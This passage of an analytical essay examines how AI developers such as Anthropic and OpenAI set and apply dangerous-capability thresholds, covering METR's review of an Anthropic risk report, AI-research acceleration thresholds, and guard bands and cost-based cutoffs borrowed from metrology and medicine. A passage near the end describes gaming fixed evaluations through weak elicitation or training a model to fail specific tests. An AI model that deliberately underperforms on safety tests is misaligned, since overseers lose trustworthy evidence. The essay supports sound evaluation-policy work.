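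Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them. Still, checking only the high answers can bias a survey, even if every correction is right. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and answered too low, the follow-up would not have caught the mistake.

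The original report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have led people to give low answers. It doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because of its own randomised trials with software developers.

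METR objected to the argument as a whole because Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously even if no single model could replace the staff.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions.

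Much of this outside evidence is missing for a model that a company uses only internally. The public can't report what such a model has or hasn't automated, so the quality of the company's own surveys and measurements matters more.

### From April to November 2026

Anthropic's next system cards also placed its models below the threshold. In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as on the expected trend line and well below its human engineers, and METR's testing was consistent with this. In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to replacing its staff.

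In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still concluded that it had not met the doubling threshold, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests could no longer measure improvements because the models had reached the top of the scale.

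The report introduced a harder test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, and 62.8% for "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Even if the test had only 100 problems, the standard error would be about 5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain Model 2's 22-point shortfall. Whether 85% is the right threshold is much less certain. CoBench also tests only whether models can solve past problems again, which is different from choosing what to work on next.

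The measured pace of progress also depends on the test used. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress, but 12.5 points ahead on CoBench. thezvi guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the broad skills that the index rewards because the model was meant for internal work. A general index can therefore miss an improvement in the skills that would speed up research.

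The Risk Report treats a doubling as an early warning rather than the danger itself. Anthropic is most worried about a feedback loop that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Compared with the policy's example of ninefold growth, that is roughly 3 to 10 times the baseline pace. The lower end is only about 1.5 times the doubled pace, so a developer that took six months to confirm a doubling could lose much of the warning time.

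In September, Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as low for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as well below its human researchers. Zinner reports that in November the company determined, based on expected progress, that it had met the threshold. These statements are compatible because a model can fall well short of replacing researchers while the company expects researchers and models together to double the pace of research. METR likewise thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, the November model, could fully automate AI research.

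The size of the jump in scores can't explain the change by itself. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend on the public index in November, and Claude Mythos Preview had been about five months ahead on Anthropic's index in April. The indices are not directly comparable, but the verdicts were opposite even though the leads were similar. The difference must have come mostly from what Anthropic believed about what caused the jump and what would happen in the following months.

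### OpenAI's factor of five

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also has thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months.

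A critic could object that nobody can measure whether a model meets these definitions. For High, OpenAI would need to know how much its researchers would achieve without AI, but few of them still work that way. It could randomly assign some projects to teams without the model, but it would lose a considerable amount of work. Even then, it would have to decide how much output a mid-career assistant adds, which varies between researchers and projects. Yet this unmeasured threshold now separates two models released together. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High, but not GPT-6.2 Sol.

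The Critical threshold is numerical, but its unit is a generation of models, and developers decide what to call a generation. If OpenAI released smaller updates more often, it could appear to speed up without making faster progress. A capability index would help, but it would have the same problems as Anthropic's slope test.

A fivefold speed-up would be much easier to detect than a doubling. In the example with two models released two months apart, the standard error of the ratio was 0.7, so a ratio of 5 would be clear at once, but a ratio of 2 would not. But the warning would come later. Four months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 20 months' worth of progress before OpenAI could confirm that the acceleration had lasted. Anthropic's threshold lets the company act on an expected doubling before it happens, which gives more time but makes the decision depend on a forecast that outsiders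 can't easily check.

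## What rule should turn an uncertain score into a decision?

Outsiders can check a decision about an uncertain result more easily if the developer has stated how it weighs a false pass, which clears a model that has crossed the threshold, against a false alarm. Let $P$ be the crossing probability, $C_{\text{pass}}$ the cost of a false pass and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of a false alarm. If the developer leaves out the safeguards, the expected cost of a mistake is $P \times C_{\text{pass}}$. If it applies them, the expected cost is $(1-P) \times C_{\text{alarm}}$. Applying them is therefore cheaper when

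$$P > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{pass}}}$$

Jiang and Yang give the same rule for approving factory processes, and Kaur applies it to releasing AI models. If a false pass is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/21, or 4.8%. With a threshold of 80 and a standard error of 3, a model that scores 75 has about that probability of having crossed the threshold, so the developer should apply the safeguards from 75 upwards. The range from 75 to 80 is a guard band, in which the developer treats a model as if it had crossed the threshold.

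| Cost of a false pass ÷ cost of a false alarm | Apply safeguards above | Cutoff score, standard error 3 | Cutoff score, standard error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 20% | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 70.7 | 76.9 |

Large disagreements about costs change the cutoff fairly little. Raising the cost ratio from 20 to 100 moves it by only two points. This assumes that errors follow a bell curve, in which large errors are very rare. If large errors are more common than that, high cost ratios call for wider bands.

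Doctors use the same arithmetic. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% implicitly regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* adds that treatment does not remove all the harm of a disease. It assigns a harm of 95 to an undetected cancer and 15 to a treated one, so detection prevents a harm of 80. An unneeded intervention has a harm of 5, so the cutoff is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

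AI safeguards are imperfect too, so $C_{\text{pass}}$ should include only the harm they would prevent. If they would prevent only half the harm, the ratio falls from 20 to 10 and the cutoff rises from 75 to 76. The cutoff rises because weaker safeguards are worth adding only when the developer is more confident that it needs them.

People who can't agree on a cost ratio can use the crossing probability $P$ to calculate the ratio at which the decision would change, which is $(1-P)/P$. That ratio is about 2.2 for the model that scored 79.5 with a standard error of 1, and about 43 for the model that scored 70 with a standard error of 5. Anyone who thinks the true cost ratio is anywhere between 2.2 and 43 should want safeguards on the first model but not on the second.

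### What a better test is worth

Reducing the standard error from 3 to 1 narrows the guard band from 5 points to 1.7, but takes nine times as many questions. Whether the extra questions are worth paying for depends on the score. Even for a test that would settle the question completely, a developer should pay no more than the expected cost of the mistake it might make without the test. Here is that expected cost for a standard error of 3 and a cost ratio of 20.

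| Score | Crossing probability | Decision without the test | Most the test is worth, as a share of the cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.04% | no safeguards | 0.9% |
| 75 | 4.8% | either | 95% |
| 80 | 50% | safeguards | 50% |
| 85 | 95% | safeguards | 4.8% |

The test is most useful at a score of 75, where the developer has no good reason to prefer either decision, even though the outcome is much less certain at 80. At 80, the developer would apply the safeguards without the test, so the test can only help by showing that they are unnecessary, and there is a 50% chance that it won't.

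Extra test questions can be worth paying for even though they leave some doubt. Suppose a model scores 76 with a standard error of 3. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the standard error and move the cutoff to 77.5. There is a 72% chance that the new score would fall below that cutoff, which would let the developer leave out the safeguards. The expected cost of a mistake would fall from 91% of the cost of a false alarm to 28%, so the developer should be willing to spend up to 63% of the cost of a false alarm on the extra questions. That is about $6 million if a false alarm would lose it $10 million in sales.

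Testing for rare harms can quickly become impractical. Kaur considers a regulator who regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks that a worrying harm rate and half that rate are equally likely. Before allowing the release, the regulator needs to see no harm on 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, and on 92,097 prompts if it is 0.01%.

### Guard bands and pass marks

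Factories and laboratories have used guard bands for decades. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), an edition of the metrology guide with the metal container example, calls a rule without a guard band "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the customer share the consequences of mistakes. A guard band of two standard errors cuts the highest possible chance that an accepted item is bad from 50% to 2.3%, which is the right choice if a false acceptance is about 43 times as bad as a false rejection.

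ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists other guard band widths in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). One, from the 2017 version of an international standard for measuring manufactured parts, is about 1.66 standard errors, almost exactly the width in the example with a cost ratio of 20.

Guard bands also lead to good items being rejected. OIML describes a machine that makes electrical resistors, of which about 10 in 100 are out of tolerance. The factory measures each one and uses a narrow guard band of half a standard error. Of every 100 resistors, it accepts 84, only one of which is bad, and rejects 16, of which 7 are good.

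A guard band can also protect against false alarms. If the speed limit is 100 kilometres an hour and a radar gun has a standard error of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should give a ticket only when the gun reads about 107 or more. A developer that applied the same rule to dangerous capabilities would add safeguards only once it was almost certain that a model had those capabilities. That would make sense only if a false alarm were about a thousand times as harmful as a false pass.

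Examiners disagree about whether to raise or lower the pass mark to allow for uncertainty. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are ‘Deployment Ready’ Using Standard Setting* describes an assessment whose organisers lowered the pass mark by one standard error because they were worried about failing people who would be safe to work with extra supervision. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* makes the same adjustment. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, a study of a practical examination for doctors in training, instead adds one standard error to the pass mark.

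If the errors are normally distributed and the examiners know nothing else about the candidates, lowering the pass mark by one standard error is right when wrongly failing someone is about five times as bad as wrongly passing them. Raising it by one standard error is right when the reverse is true. Either can be reasonable, since a supervised health worker whose skills are slightly too weak may do less harm than an unsupervised doctor with the same shortfall. But examiners who make either adjustment out of habit have treated one mistake as about five times as bad as the other without discussing it.

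### Where the comparison breaks down

OIML's method assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant bias it knows about. AI developers often know that weak elicitation has lowered a score but not by how much. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests that better prompts and tools would add 5 points, give or take 3. The developer then has to set the cutoff below the limit by those 5 points plus 1.67 times the combined error of 4.2, which lowers the cutoff from 75 to about 68. Even an unlimited number of questions would raise it only to 70, because more questions would not reduce the uncertainty about elicitation.

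The threshold may also be in the wrong place. *Psychometrics for physicians* warns that examiners can set a pass mark too high or too low, and so pass or fail the wrong candidates. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) notes that standard methods for checking products omit this source of error. That is reasonable for a resistor, whose tolerance is part of its specification, but less so for a benchmark threshold of 80 that stands in for the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If experts are unsure by 4 points where that threshold belongs, the combined error in the margin is 5 points instead of 3, and the cutoff falls to about 72 before any allowance for elicitation.

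Developers also have no reference standard to check their decisions against. A factory can remeasure a sample of resistors with a much more accurate meter and count its mistakes, but a developer can't find out how many of the models it cleared could really have helped someone make a biological weapon. So nobody can check whether a calculated 4.8% was correct. Testing the procedure on a model known to have a capability helps, but only for capabilities that some available model already has.

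It is also harder to agree on how bad each kind of error would be. ILAC's guidelines leave the choice of rule to the customer who receives the verdict, because the customer takes the risk. With AI, the developer chooses the rule and bears the losses from false alarms, while the public would bear most of the harm from a false pass. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries usually set their criteria by the severity and likelihood of harm, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. A capability threshold does not include an estimate of the harm a false pass would cause.

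A guard band can therefore look more rigorous than it is. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) used one to decide whether an AI system that reads sensors underground was ready for use. The system sometimes gave an answer from a category that was absent when the researchers measured again. Random guessing would do this 55.8% of the time, and the researchers set the limit at half that rate, 27.9%. Any limit is better than none, but they used a round fraction instead of calculating the band's width from the measurement error or the costs.

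### Single cutoffs and undecided verdicts

A single cutoff at the threshold is the right rule when the two mistakes are equally bad, and anyone can check whether a developer followed it. Developers also need a way to reduce many results to one decision. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, plots a model's success rate against task difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate chosen beforehand, such as 10%. Irregular acknowledges that this loses information. Choosing 10% instead of 50% works much like a guard band, because it counts abilities that the model shows only occasionally.

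Verdicts with more than two categories keep some of that information. ILAC describes a scheme with four: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a threshold of 80 and a guard band of two standard errors, the developer's model would pass with a score below 74, pass conditionally from 74 to 80, fail conditionally from 80 to 86, and fail above 86. *Making students' marks fair* suggests replacing the single pass mark with a range where borderline students can take another test, since errors matter only for students near the mark.

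But after an "undecided" verdict, the developer still has to use the model with or without the safeguards while the extra testing goes on. If the default is to leave them out, the verdict has the same effect as a pass, and if the default is to apply them, it has the same effect as a guard band.

The boundaries of the undecided range should depend on what further testing costs. Suppose a conclusive test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. With a standard error of 3 and a cost ratio of 20, the test is worth running for scores between about 72 and 84. The range extends further below the threshold than above it because a false pass costs more than a false alarm. If the test costs more than a false alarm, as a long laboratory trial might, it is not worth running at any score, and the developer should use the cutoff of 75.

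### Warning levels and gradual safeguards

Anterola and colleagues propose several thresholds for cyberattacks instead of one: help with multi-step operations, finding software flaws without human help, and breaking into well-defended systems from start to finish. A model meets the lowest threshold when its completion rate on the 32-step cyber range is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. They intend this definition to keep the result from depending on a single noisy run, but one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. The rule is still sensible because one genuine completion proves that the model can do it. In a later evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview's count rose from 3 completions in 10 attempts to 6. Either count would have triggered the rule, even though the margin changed a lot.

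The choice between the two ends of the interval matters more when the threshold is above zero. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate and a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from about 3% to 56%. If the rule uses the lower end, the model stays below the threshold, and a developer can avoid triggering the rule by running few attempts. Using the upper end instead counts the model as having crossed, so the developer has to run more attempts to show that the model is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, which also prevents a developer from passing by testing less.

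Warning levels are especially useful in biology, where nobody can ethically test the whole process of making a weapon. A developer can still measure how much a model shortens one laboratory step, or how often an expert has to correct its advice. But when a model reaches an early level, the developer may still know little about how close it is to the dangerous capability.

A developer can also add safeguards in layers as the score rises. Suppose each layer halves the remaining harm, and a false pass without any safeguards is 80 times as bad as adding one layer. The first layer prevents half the harm, so it is worth adding when the crossing probability exceeds 2.5%. The second prevents a quarter, so the probability must exceed 5%, and this requirement doubles with each further layer. With a threshold of 80 and a standard error of 3, the developer would add the layers at the following scores.

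| Layer | Crossing probability at which it is worth adding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 74.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 75.1 |
| 3 | 10% | 76.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 77.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 79.2 |
| 6 | 80% | 82.5 |

If safeguards are added in layers at different scores, a half-point error adds or removes at most one layer. With a single cutoff, the same error could determine whether the model gets any safeguards. Layering works for safeguards such as monitoring, limits on use and checks on customers, but not for a decision that can't be partly made or reversed, such as publishing a model for anyone to copy.

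### Probabilistic risk models

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to treating a model as risky on one side of a capability cutoff and safe on the other. They propose estimating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. New evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others through Bayes' theorem.

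An invented example about phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, shows how test results and defenses both change a risk estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model writes expert-level messages. A campaign that uses the model succeeds 10% of the time if the model writes at that level and 2% of the time if it doesn't, so the overall chance of success is 4.4%. The model then passes a writing test that 90% of expert-level models and 20% of other models pass. The probability that it writes at expert level rises to 66%, and the campaign's chance of success rises to 7.3%. If better email filters later halve both success rates, that chance falls to 3.6%. The risk is now lower than at the start, but a capability threshold would not reflect the change because the model is just as capable.

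Jackson and colleagues prefer these networks to high-medium-low labels, which are too coarse to track small changes, and to simulations that need a long record of past incidents. A network can combine test results with expert opinion when data are scarce. The researchers acknowledge that experts disagree, that industry reports may exaggerate threats, and that someone has to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers. There is also no dataset of intolerable outcomes for validating the network. They accept that statistics can't settle what counts as "intolerable" and that society has to decide.

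A risk model is therefore better used to supply probabilities and costs to a decision rule than to replace one. Its estimates can also be so uncertain that they support only the clearest decisions. Under the main assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, keeping the extra expected harm from a model like Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require a developer to limit exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. That figure depends on an estimate of annual cybercrime damage whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the extra harm is proportional to existing damage, the permitted exposure could range from 0.75% to 7.5%. Full public access exceeds the limit throughout that range, though by a very uncertain margin.

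### Would developers follow such rules?

One objection to guard bands is that they produce many false alarms. The factory threw away seven good resistors for every nine bad ones, and in AI the share of false alarms would be higher. If models' true levels are spread evenly around the threshold of 80 and the standard error is 3, about 77% of models that score between 75 and 80 are below the threshold, so safeguards on models in that range would usually be unnecessary.

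If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is still worth following. Applying safeguards to every model in the band does harm equivalent to 0.77 false alarms per model, while leaving them out does harm equivalent to about 4.5. The objection is stronger if the developer has underestimated the harm of a false alarm, which includes the chance that people stop taking alarms seriously or that the company abandons the rule. If a false alarm is four times as bad as assumed, the ratio falls to 5 and the cutoff should be about 77. The developer should then publish the new ratio rather than keep the old rule and make exceptions.

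Graded rules give a developer more thresholds to dispute, and it may narrowly win each dispute, but each win gains it less. Under the six-layer rule, arguing a score down by half a point removes at most one layer of safeguards, while under a single cutoff it can remove them all. Graded rules are easiest to manipulate when the levels are descriptions such as "meaningful help", so the levels should be numbers wherever possible, with the safeguards for each one chosen beforehand.

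Fixed rules can be gamed, because a developer that knows the exact test and cutoff can work towards a convenient score. For dangerous capabilities, that means a low score, so the developer might put little effort into elicitation or train the model to fail those particular tasks. Keeping the questions secret while making the rule public makes such training harder. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold the questions and that independent evaluators check whether the test can support the claim. The rule should also require a minimum elicitation effort, since secret questions don't prevent weak prompting.

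Leaving the decision to judgement avoids some of this, but the people judging usually work for the company that would lose money from a delay. Incomplete evidence also makes it easier to argue for release, since one missing step is enough to doubt that a model could complete an attack. Even so, developers have so far often treated uncertain models as having crossed a threshold. But they usually had safeguards ready, and they may stop doing this if safeguards become much more expensive.

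One compromise is to let experts add safeguards on their own judgement, but require outside approval before they remove any that the rule calls for. They could then respond to a danger that the test missed. This would lead to more false alarms, because it would be harder to correct test errors that make a model look dangerous.

### What a report should state

Testing laboratories already have rules for reporting a verdict. ILAC summarises an international standard under which a laboratory and its customer agree on the decision rule before the measurement. The report has to identify the results that the verdict covers, the specification and the rule, and give the measurement uncertainty when it affects the verdict. An AI developer could do the same in a few lines. Here is an invented example for a model that scores 76.

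| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 76% of tasks solved |
| Error | standard error of 3 points, from 200 independent tasks with one attempt each |
| Threshold | 80%, with the reason for choosing it |
| Elicitation | the tools, training, attempts and computing budget; outsiders may add 5 points, give or take 3 |
| Crossing probability | 9% as tested, 59% with the allowance for better elicitation |
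| Rule | safeguards above 4.8%, because a false pass costs 20 times as much as a false alarm; published before the test |
| Decision | safeguards applied |

Readers can use the estimate, error and threshold to see how far the model is from the threshold and how well the developer knows that distance. They can use the crossing probability to see which side the model is probably on. The report should include both probabilities because most of the doubt in this example comes from elicitation, which the standard error leaves out. Readers can also accept the evidence but disagree about how much worse a false pass is than unnecessary safeguards. Someone who thinks it is only five times as bad would have left out the safeguards at 9% but would apply them at 59%.

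Kaur proposes a longer template for tests in which a model gave no harmful responses. It includes what counts as one trial, how strongly the trials are related, and how often the procedure succeeds against a model known to have the capability. The definition of a trial matters because readers can otherwise mistake one rate for another. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could therefore estimate how many prompts were risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

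Developers could usually provide most of this information without running new tests. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Some details of dangerous tasks should stay secret, but a developer can publish a score, its error and the rule without revealing those details.
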